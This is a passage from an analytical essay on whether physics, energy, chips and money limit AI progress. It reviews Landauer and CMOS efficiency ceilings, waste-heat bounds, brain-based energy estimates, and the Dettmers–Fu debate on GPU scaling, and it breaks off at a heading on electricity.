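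Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, CMOS could reach its ceiling, a 200-fold gain, in about 21 years, while a three-millionfold gain would take about 58. Gains beyond the ceiling would need another technology. Ho and colleagues exclude several candidates from their estimate, including optical connections, analogue computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible logic. Their ceiling depends partly on physics, but it applies only to CMOS. Whether any of the alternatives will work well enough to replace CMOS is an engineering question.

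### A price that looks like a limit

*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, the LessWrong post discussed at the start, derives a minimum price of about 1 euro per 10²² FLOP from its assumption about the Landauer limit. If electricity costs 0.20 euros a kilowatt-hour, 1 euro buys 5 kilowatt-hours, or 1.8 × 10⁷ joules. Doing 10²² operations with that energy requires an efficiency of about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J.

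| | FLOP/J |
|---|---|
| Today's chips, 8-bit | about 10¹³ |
| CMOS ceiling, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Implied by the LessWrong price | about 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer-based ceiling, 8-bit | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The implied efficiency is more than 50 times that of today's chips, so the price is not a simple extrapolation from current electricity bills. But the efficiency is also only about 1/50,000 of the Landauer-based ceiling, and it falls between the two estimates for CMOS. The price therefore reflects a particular technology rather than a physical limit. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection, that the calculation behind the price made conservative assumptions based on current human technology.

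The electricity wouldn't be especially expensive either. At 1 euro per 10²² FLOP, a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use 10 million euros of electricity, compared with about 560 million on today's chips at their peak efficiency. The chips themselves also cost more than the electricity to run them. In 2023 an H100 cost around $30,000, and the electricity to run it at full power for five years cost about $3,000. Energy would eventually limit how much compute a fixed budget can buy, as Ho and colleagues argue, but chips would have to become much cheaper first.

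### Room for better software and more chips

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much effective compute could be gained, besides through better chips, from software and from producing more chips. These estimates are much less secure than the one for chip efficiency, because they aren't based on a law like Landauer's.

For software, they start from a rough figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for everything a human brain computes while learning over a lifetime. They then suppose a future model, which they call GPT-6, takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of its operations is as useful as one in the brain, training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying, their learning material could be better, and evolution probably didn't find the best learning algorithm. The total is 9 to 15 orders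 of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The first five orders of magnitude depend on a guess about GPT-6's training compute. If the model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the gap would be only three orders, so a higher guess leaves more room for improvement. The other four to ten orders are a judgement about how inefficient human learning is. Even the low total of nine orders would be a billionfold gain, but nobody has shown that an algorithm this efficient exists.

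The estimate for growth in chip production is about five orders of magnitude. AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Davidson and colleagues think this share could grow a hundredfold. They also suggest that solar power on Earth could increase humanity's total energy supply by a factor of 3,000. Together, the two increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000.

The factor of 3,000 seems too high for any technology now in use. Each year, people consume roughly 600 exajoules of energy (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), and about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight reach the Earth. Three thousand times present consumption would be about a third of that sunlight. Ordinary solar panels convert less than a quarter of the light that hits them, so they couldn't supply this much even if they covered the entire planet. A factor of 30 would still increase the energy available for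 AI 3,000-fold.

Multiplied together, the estimates for chip efficiency and chip production imply that compute could grow about a trillionfold. If all AI compute grew fourfold a year, as the compute for the largest training runs has done, it would reach that limit in about 20 years. Present growth rates therefore can't last for many decades, even on generous assumptions about physics.

### Waste heat

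Computers turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu build their argument on this. They treat solar and wind power as safe, because these redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, while fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat. They write the bound as

C = E_limit − (E_base − E_opt + E_AI)

E_base is the heat that civilisation gives off without AI, E_opt is the heat that AI prevents by making other activities more efficient, and E_AI is the heat from AI itself. C is the margin left before total heat reaches E_limit, beyond which they expect ecological collapse.

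Every quantity here is a rate of energy release, so the bound makes physical sense, but Zhu and Zhu never give E_limit a value, so we can't tell from the formula how close the limit is. They don't want AI to stop growing. They expect the savings from AI to exceed the heat it produces at first, for instance by finding better routes for cargo ships, and they suggest eventually moving data centres into orbit. That would require several square kilometres of radiators, because a vacuum carries no heat away by conduction or convection.

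Waste heat is a physical limit for a planet running on nuclear or fossil energy, but it is a long way from constraining AI now. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 3.8 million exajoules a year. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 1% more heat would warm it by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7°C, leaving aside feedbacks such as melting ice. One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is more than 60 times all the energy people use today. With that much power, today's chips could complete a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP every eight seconds.

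The faster energy use grows, the sooner it reaches a physical limit. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C, which it calls the Kelvin limit. The time is k/r, where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the logarithm of the factor by which energy use can still grow. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about this work, reports a time of 67 years for k = 10 and growth of 15% a year. It adds that the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before its water boiled.

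A k of 10 means growth by a factor of about 22,000, which fits if the starting point is all human energy use. The calculation therefore assumes that the whole world's energy use grows as fast as AI's. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI at 1.5% of electricity in 2024, which is closer to the share that Davidson and colleagues give for all data centres. Even from that starting point, AI's energy use growing at 15% a year would take a little over a century to reach the Kelvin limit by itself. Nachtrieb and Smith say that technological efficiency can't bypass the limit. Efficiency doesn't affect how much heat the planet can shed, but it lets people do more computing within that limit.

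The sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), gives a much shorter deadline. It projects that heat from human activity will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, even if the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat the planet absorbs and the heat it emits, stays constant. That imbalance is now roughly 500 terawatts, mainly because of greenhouse gases, while all the world's data centres together draw about 0.05 terawatts. The projection is therefore mostly a warning about climate change, to which data centres contribute far more through the carbon dioxide from their power stations than through the heat from their chips.

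### Joules and intelligence

All these limits concern erasures, arithmetic or heat. Nobody knows the least energy that a given level of intelligence requires, so nobody can derive a limit on intelligence from these limits.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, by Takahashi and Hayashi, comes closest to providing a unit. It proposes measuring how many bits a system learns about the structure of its environment per joule it uses, and how many bits of control it has per joule. A robot that could reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes would have three bits of control. If a system has to reuse its memory, and the energy count includes everything this takes, the learning measure can't exceed 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. The paper suggests the same scale for control, but only as a benchmark.

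Takahashi and Hayashi illustrate the learning measure by comparing how many bits two small language models need to encode the same text. The larger model needed 2.98 bits per token and the smaller one 3.44, a saving of about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion more joules, so the extra training gained about 0.1 bits per joule, some 21 orders of magnitude below the Landauer scale. The gain would be ten times as large if they had tested the models on ten billion tokens. They accept that such numbers depend on the benchmark, and they don't offer them as a universal score for intelligence. A system can also learn many bits without becoming good at achieving anything.

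The choice of what to count can change the result enormously. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* describes a calculation by Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, who treat a token as 12 bits. This gives a Landauer minimum of 12 × kT ln 2, or about 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token, and today's systems use about 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much. Davidson and colleagues found a gap of only three million because they counted the arithmetic. Twelve bits would cover erasing the finished token but none of the work of choosing it, so the minimum would be the same for a token picked at random.

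Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, try to derive a general law by assuming that every distinguishable change in a physical system needs a minimum product of energy and time, κ. They infer that handling I bits needs a product of at least κI, then replace κ with kT ln 2 to recover Landauer's result. But κ is in joule-seconds and kT ln 2 is in joules, so the substitution doesn't work. Their I also measures how many different inputs a system can tell apart, so a high I is little evidence that the system responds to them intelligently.

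Sandberg doubts that any energy estimate can set a useful bound before people understand intelligence, because the energy a task requires depends heavily on how a system does it. A person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer using a compact representation of the list sorts it almost instantly. Other kinds of thinking might allow similar shortcuts, but the Landauer limit doesn't indicate which.

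## Energy estimates based on the human brain

The human brain runs on between 10 and 20 watts. It is the only thing known to have human-level intelligence, so people often start from it when they estimate how much energy an intelligent machine would need. Some calculate the power a computer would use to do everything a brain does, and get figures beyond what civilisation can generate. Others take the brain's low consumption as proof that intelligence doesn't need much energy.

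In an early estimate, the theoretical physicist Krauss (2015, *What, Me Worry?*) wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need over 10 terawatts, given the electronics of the time, or about half the power all of humanity was using. He estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, which is 10¹² times less. The number of operations a computer could do per watt had been doubling about every three years. At that rate, computers would need about 40 doublings, or 120 years, to match the brain's efficiency.

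Krauss thought 40 doublings extremely unlikely without a basic change in how computers work. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate that conventional chips can improve about 200-fold, which is fewer than eight doublings. Krauss could imagine no other obstacle in principle to a truly self-aware machine, so his argument was about when such machines would arrive.

The weak point in Krauss's estimate is the 10-terawatt figure, which he doesn't derive. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg works backwards from it. The average computer at the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 10²² on more efficient graphics chips. The only published estimate of the brain's computing that Sandberg found in this range assumes the brain has far more computing elements than neurons, possibly down to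 individual protein molecules. The research group AI Impacts had collected several estimates, with a median of 10¹⁸ operations a second. On the same graphics chips, that would take a gigawatt, a ten-thousandth of Krauss's figure.

### A formula for superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, show their working and reach a far larger number. They multiply four quantities:

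E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_ASI is the power an artificial superintelligence would draw, and E_brain is the power of one human brain, 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. Their best guess is

12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

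This is about 2% of the Sun's total output. A more optimistic estimate sets G to 1 and gives 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. The paper describes this figure, which still includes the factor of 3, as the power needed to surpass a single brain.

They take that 3 from the chimpanzee brain, which is about a third the size of ours. They set G to the world's population because people achieve so much collectively. They also say that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, but the formula multiplies by all eight billion. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't support multiplying by the whole population, since it suggests that tripling brain size is enough for a huge difference in intelligence.

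Most of the energy comes from f, which they base on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating ten million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours for one second of brain activity. The ratio follows in four steps:

1. Running at 270 kilowatts for eight hours takes 7.8 × 10⁹ joules.
2. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 times as many, so one second of its activity would take 7.8 × 10¹³ joules.
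3. A real brain uses 12 joules in that second.
4. Dividing the second figure by the third gives about 6.5 × 10¹².

Stiefel and Coggan estimate that a simulated human brain uses 2.7 × 10¹³ times as much energy as a biological one. They compare the simulation's power, 2.7 gigawatts, with a biological brain's 12 watts, then multiply the ratio by 30,000 because the simulation runs that many times slower than real time. But 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10⁸, and they use 9 × 10⁸ without explaining the difference. Their estimate is therefore about four times as high as it would be with the ratio of 2.25 × 10⁸.

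The correction barely affects their conclusion, because the optimistic version would still need almost 200 times the capacity of the United States. Other choices matter much more. Stiefel and Coggan allow that an emulation without precise biological detail might use a thousandth of the energy. They also mention Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, and by their figures it did about 15 times as many operations per joule as the Blue Brain machine. The table applies these changes one after another, using only numbers from the paper:

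| Calculation | Power | Share of US generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the intelligence of 8 billion people | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W | 6.5 trillion times |
| Three times one person | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 810 times |
| The same with f recomputed | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ W | 190 times |
| Equal to one person | 7.8 × 10¹³ W | 65 times |
| With the thousandfold saving | 7.8 × 10¹⁰ W | 6.5% |
| On hardware as efficient as Frontier | 5 × 10⁹ W | 0.4% |

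Five gigawatts would be an absurd amount of power for one human-level mind, but several large power stations could supply it. Stiefel and Coggan claim that any reasonable assumptions put the requirement orders of magnitude above the energy use of a large industrial nation. Their own numbers don't support this for a human-level machine, although they could fairly answer that one such machine isn't a superintelligence.

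### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

Every row of the table depends on Stiefel and Coggan's premise that a machine, whatever its design, can equal human intelligence only if it performs computations as complex as the brain's at the same rate. They give the analogy of an ox and a car, which are very different but do the same work when they pull a cart a given distance.

The ox-and-cart comparison undermines the Blue Brain estimate. The work required depends on the cart, so simulating the muscle fibres of an ox wouldn't show how much fuel a car needs to pull it. The Blue Brain figure is much more like the energy needed to run that simulation than the energy needed to pull the cart. Most physical things take a lot of computation to simulate in detail. Tracking every molecule in a cooling cup of tea would overwhelm any supercomputer, but the tea isn't performing an enormous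 calculation.

By a rough estimate, the Blue Brain machine running at its rated speed would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations to simulate one second of human brain activity. If the brain itself performed that many operations on the 12 joules it uses each second, it would manage about 3.5 × 10²² operations per joule, about 100 times what the Landauer limit allows even if each operation erased only one bit. Unless brains compute almost reversibly, most of those operations must be needed only to describe neurons in numbers.

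Sandberg wrote his objections in reply to Krauss, but they apply at least as well to the later paper. He first argues that a simpler model of a neuron may be good enough. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. A model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may still produce the right behaviour, which would reduce the energy estimate by about two orders of magnitude. Hardware built for one kind of calculation can reduce it by another one or two. The combined reduction is a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is similar to or somewhat larger than the reduction Stiefel and Coggan concede.

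His most important objection is that a computer can often do a task, such as sorting a list, far more directly than a brain. Training a neural network is another example. The standard method, backpropagation, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them all accordingly. Neurons probably can't do this directly, because each has only local information, but chips do it very efficiently. Sandberg noted in 2015 that a network could learn to recognise objects in an afternoon, while a baby takes many months. Graphics chips could also transcribe speech reasonably well. That is a small part of what a brain does, but surely more than the hundred-billionth that Krauss's estimate would imply.

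Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's exact structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation by some means. They argue that a single neuron does complex processing and that its output depends on its genes, proteins and energy supply, so the highly simplified neurons of artificial networks "will certainly not suffice". They dismiss clever algorithms as "neither robust, flexible nor adaptable".

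They also don't count success in limited domains, including chess, solving mazes and writing text, as evidence of equal intelligence, which they say requires replicating the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. This is a reasonable definition of human-level intelligence, and they are right that a chess program doesn't meet it. But the definition doesn't establish how much computation such a machine needs. A neuron's internal chemistry may be very important for its growth, nutrition and survival without contributing much to thinking.

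AI systems in 2026 provide a better test of the premise than any that existed when the paper was written. If the world's data centres used all of the roughly 0.05 terawatts they draw to run current AI chips at peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a second, barely more than the Blue Brain extrapolation requires for one human brain. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a tiny part of that capacity, completes about half of METR's software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Either programming takes a minute fraction of a human brain's computation, or computers can do it with much less computation than brains use. In either case, the premise fails for that kind of work, at least as a guide to energy.

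The estimate could still hold for a complete human mind, since even the best models that Epoch AI tried on its own work did worse than its employees. Stiefel and Coggan also wrote that even building a footpath requires more computation than any advanced AI system of 2023 could manage, and programming benchmarks are weak evidence about physical work like this. But each new domain that machines master with modest energy use leaves fewer abilities that could require the missing terawatts.

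Brains and machines can also be compared by energy per task, although the data are poor. *LLMs are as energy efficient as brains*, a blogger's rough estimate, says a human brain uses about 135 watt-hours on a professional task, working for nearly seven hours at 20 watts. It says an AI system would take four and a half minutes and use 50 to 500 watt-hours. These figures depend on guesses about how many tokens a task needs, and people often have to check or redo the AI's work. But even if the estimate for AI were a thousand times too low, the gap between brain and machine would be billions of times smaller than f.

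In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made a similar claim, reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said that AI has probably already caught up with people in the energy needed to answer a question, not counting training. He had earlier said that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in about a minute. That average is OpenAI's own figure from June 2025, before GPT-5, and queries that need long reasoning use much more. The claim is therefore plausible for questions that would take a person several minutes, but nobody outside the company can check it properly.

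### The brain as an existence proof

A brain draws 12 to 20 watts, so it uses between 2 and 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. In that time, a person learns to walk, talk, read and perhaps do calculus on about 3 megawatt-hours, which would cost $300 as electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The brain therefore shows that the laws of physics don't require terawatts of power for human-level intelligence, whatever other obstacles engineers face in building such a machine.

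Krauss would accept this, and so would Stiefel and Coggan, who say that superintelligence isn't impossible in principle and suggest that engineers might build it from large organic molecules arranged somewhat like a brain. So their barrier is a limit on one technology, silicon chips, though they present it as a consequence of the "basic thermodynamics of computation". The existence proof doesn't show that silicon can be as efficient as a brain, or that anyone will work out how to build such a system.

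A common objection is that the 3 megawatt-hours leave out most of the energy required. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the animals that lived during that time used a vast amount of energy. Altman used the same idea for the opposite purpose, to make AI look energy-efficient. He said that training a human takes 20 years of food, plus the evolution of the 100 billion people who ever lived.

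The rejoinder doesn't affect whether physics allows intelligence on 20 watts, because the energy used to find a design is separate from the energy used to run it. The human genome holds about 700 megabytes, and copying it for each new person takes almost no energy. Developers also don't have to repeat evolution's search. Evolution worked blindly and had to keep every intermediate animal alive, whereas engineers can choose what to try and can train their models on text that people have already written. That text also complicates Altman's comparison, because if the energy behind human evolution and culture counts toward a person's total, some of it should count toward the AI's too.

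The rejoinder still has some merit as a point about discovery, because nobody knows how much search it takes to find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) describes a study by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the compute needed to train a human-level AI. Her estimates run from about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on what one person's brain computes in a lifetime, to 10⁵⁰, based on what all animals' brains have computed during evolution. The choice between these two baselines changes the estimate by 26 orders of magnitude, more than any other choice in this debate.

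Allyn-Feuer and Sanders favour basing estimates on the lifetime figure, although they think a brain does much more computing than Cotra assumed. They argue that a genome of a few billion bits is too small to hold the results of far more computation than a brain performs. This argument isn't convincing, because even a short answer can take a huge amount of computation to find. Finding a 128-bit cipher key by trial and error, for example, could take trillions of years.

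*No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a better argument for the lifetime figure: training a model resembles the learning a person does after birth. On this view, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about a billion seconds, or 31 years, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have already trained models with more compute than this, and those models still learn many things less efficiently than people do. So either a brain computes more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or its learning algorithm is much better than the ones developers use. In the second case, the obstacle would be a missing idea, and using more energy would be only one way to make up for it.

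### How much computing a brain does

Estimates of the brain's computing speed differ enormously, and so do estimates of the energy a machine would need to match it. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, gives an estimate near the low end. He assumes that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds. He counts one floating-point operation per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a conservative upper bound for an AGI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

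Byrnes thinks the true requirement could be much lower, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithms could run them directly. He gives the example of a laptop, which can multiply two numbers in a few steps. It could also get the same answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, but this would be orders of magnitude slower.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They begin with Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ and make two corrections. First, real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. In a 2021 experiment, researchers needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of one cortical neuron, which adds three orders of magnitude. Second, a neuron also computes when it does not fire. They compare counting only the signals to estimating the size of a file by counting only the 1s. Neurons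 can fire about 100 times a second, so this correction adds two more orders of magnitude. The result is at the top of the range of 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ that Joseph Carlsmith found when he compared several methods.

Both corrections have a reasonable basis but probably overstate what a machine needs. The 2021 experiment measured how hard it is to imitate a neuron with a particular kind of network, and much of the behaviour it imitated may not matter for thought. A program that adds up incoming signals can skip connections from silent neurons, although today's AI chips aren't very good at this. But Byrnes's estimate of one operation per signal could just as easily be too low, particularly for learning, which may depend on slow chemical changes inside the synapse.

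The table shows the power and rental cost that these estimates imply. The power column assumes that current chips run at their peak efficiency of about 10¹³ 8-bit operations per joule, and it excludes cooling. The rental column uses Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's optimistic 2023 price of $2.50 an hour for an NVIDIA H100, which they expect to perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Power | Rental cost per hour |
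|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 10 watts | $0.25 |
| Cotra, upper figure | 10¹⁶ | 1 kilowatt | $25 |
| AI Impacts, median | 10¹⁸ | 100 kilowatts | $2,500 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10²⁰ | 10 megawatts | $250,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 10²¹ | 100 megawatts | $2.5 million |

If hardware has continued to get about 30% cheaper a year, the rental costs in 2026 would be about a third of these. At the highest estimate, the equivalent of one person would then cost over $800,000 an hour. No employer would pay that for ordinary work, though a government might for something it badly wanted. But 100 megawatts is a fraction of what the largest data centres draw, so even at this estimate, the existing power supply could run a human-level machine.

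A participant in the LessWrong discussion claims that a computer could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. This is slightly overstated, since that much power, 200 kilowatts, costs $20 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, which is more than most minimum wages. At 1,000 times the brain's power, the cost would be $2 an hour. A machine can therefore be far less efficient than a brain and still compete with people on energy costs, so an energy argument against AGI works only if machines use well over 10,000 times as much power as a brain.

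The low estimates also have a weakness, because they count only arithmetic and leave out memory. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes, but the gaming graphics card Byrnes considers holds 24 gigabytes. He replies that the brain stores very little information per synapse, perhaps 10 to 100 gigabytes in total. His main evidence is that language models fit a great deal of knowledge into a similar space. If he is wrong and a brain-sized model needs one byte per synapse, it would have to be spread over thousands of these cards, even if one card could do all the arithmetic.

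Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the brain as the best available starting point for estimating how much computation AGI will need, without assuming that AGI will work like a brain. They give an 80% probability that it will need between a ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much computation as a brain. They define transformative AGI as AGI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they take to mean about $25 an hour. From their starting point, that requires costs to fall by at least five orders of magnitude. They expect one or two of these to come from cheaper computing, and the other three or four would have to come from AGI needing less computation than a brain. They put the chance of reaching $25 an hour by 2043 at 16%, assuming that researchers have by then found the necessary algorithms and a way to train them quickly.

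## Limits of chips, electricity and money

There is enough electricity to run a human-level machine even if the highest estimates of the brain's computing speed are correct. Training one could take far more electricity, and somebody has to build, power and pay for the chips.

In December 2025, two researchers disagreed about how much further the supply of computing power can take AI. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let models run with fewer bits per number. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers wrote that AI has "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the computing company Together AI, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu works on kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

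### The memory argument

Dettmers starts from the fact that a computer has to bring data together before it can calculate with it. His argument has five steps:

1. Useful computation involves fetching information from elsewhere and then combining it with arithmetic.
2. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper. They help less with fetching, because the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance.
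3. Memory takes up space, so much of a large memory is far from the arithmetic units. A processor's caches (its built-in stores of data) all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are further away.
4. Chips therefore devote more and more of their area to memory. Engineers could easily fit 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of arithmetic on one chip, but the memory couldn't deliver data fast enough to use it.
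5. Designers have got round this with improvements that each work only once, and they have nearly run out of them.

In an example from *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, 20 of NVIDIA's H100 chips run a 1.6-terabyte model. For each token, the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds but reading the whole model from memory takes about 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle 99.8% of the time.

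The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, because a chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. With about 500 requests at a time, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. Dettmers acknowledges that this makes large deployments very efficient if they have enough users.

Moving data always takes some time and energy, so physics does support the second step. The squared relationship is less certain. The delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because its resistance and capacitance both grow with length, but designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to the length. Physics also doesn't determine how often a program has to move data.

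The one-off improvements in the fifth step include high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips beside the processor), circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and the move from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Dettmers thinks GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018 and have gained only one-off improvements like these since. He expects better connections between chips to bring further gains, but only until 2026 or 2027.

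He then reasons that steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to provide most of that growth, but now developers have to pay for it. He concludes that further scaling will soon be "physically infeasible", but his argument shows only that it will be expensive. If a training run costs $1 billion and compute grows fourfold a year on chips that never improve, the cost reaches $16 billion after two years and $256 billion after four. Few companies could pay that, even though no physical law rules it out.

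Dettmers also defines AGI as a system that can do everything people can do, including physical work, so a machine that matched people only at intellectual work wouldn't count. He doubts that robots will have much impact outside factories, because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. The claim in his title therefore depends partly on a forecast about robotics.

### How much room Fu's reply leaves

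Fu accepts that hardware has limits but thinks AI systems are far from reaching them, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). He points out that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak computing speed, and that finished models often run at less than 10%. Developers could also train with 4-bit numbers. Current models were trained on older hardware, so nobody has yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips can produce.

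The table gives rough estimates of these gains, assuming that developers can double utilisation, the share of peak speed that they use. The gain from 4-bit training is a vendor's figure, from NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. The last two rows compare 100,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips with the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

| Change | Gain in compute | Years of fourfold growth |
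|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 20% to 40% | 2 times | 0.5 |
| 4-bit numbers replace 8-bit | 1.9 times | 0.5 |
| B200 chips replace H100s | 2.25 times | 0.6 |
| 100,000 chips replace 16,000 | 6.25 times | 1.3 |
| All four | 53 times | 2.9 |

Fu's gains would therefore sustain fourfold growth for nearly three years. About two of those years would come from buying newer chips and larger clusters, and only about one from using chips better.

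Even that year may be optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trained for 72 days, which works out at about 40% of its chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so a later model that achieves 20% of it does no more arithmetic per chip than Llama did. The memory problem that Dettmers describes may therefore partly explain the low utilisation. Better kernels can reduce the time chips spend waiting, but they can increase speed at most fivefold from 20% utilisation.

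Dettmers and Fu later debated their essays in *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast. They agreed that it is important to make AI useful and spread it through the economy. Fu said that AI agents can already help with GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming there is. Dettmers is sceptical about AGI but considers AI useful, and he told listeners to use agents or be left behind.

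### Checking the claims against 2026

Dettmers's deadline for scaling falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right. His claims about chips are easier to check.

*B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared two generations of NVIDIA chips on the same language model and found that the newer B200 offered up to 3.65 times the performance per dollar of the H200. When both chips used 8-bit numbers and ran at a typical speed, the advantage was only 1.22 times, because they spent most of their time reading memory. Most of the improvement came from 4-bit numbers, which the H200 has no circuits for.

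This is close to what Dettmers described. Buyers got the full improvement, but they can't repeat it many times, because two more halvings would reduce four bits to one. So far, the loss of accuracy has been small. When NVIDIA converted the DeepSeek-R1 model from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, its score on GPQA, a set of science questions, fell from 81 to 80, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 89 to 91.

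The claim that "GPUs no longer improve" is too strong even at a fixed precision. NVIDIA's Rubin chip performs about 3.4 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100. Connecting chips more tightly has brought larger gains. NVIDIA's GB300 system links 72 chips in one rack, and SemiAnalysis measured it at up to 65 times the performance of H100s when both used 8-bit numbers. That figure is a best case and isn't adjusted for price. Dettmers expected gains from racks, so these gains contradict him only if they continue beyond 2027.

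His suggestion that AI progress might be reaching a plateau has held up less well. In June 2026 the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at its earlier rate, though not all of the increase came from scaling.

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis's founder Dylan Patel explains why an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago. Chips normally lose value as better ones appear, but they can gain value when demand grows faster than supply. Developers then get less benefit from technical improvements than the specifications suggest.

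The computer scientist John Hennessy says in his Stanford lecture slides that demand for AI computing has grown about twice as fast as GPU performance. Developers therefore have to make up the difference with more chips and longer training, which require more electricity and money.

### A forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the world could support by 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. That would continue the trend of fourfold growth a year. These are its ranges for each constraint:

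| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

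Epoch expected electricity to run short first and chips second. It estimated what would be technically feasible and left open whether companies would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Electricity

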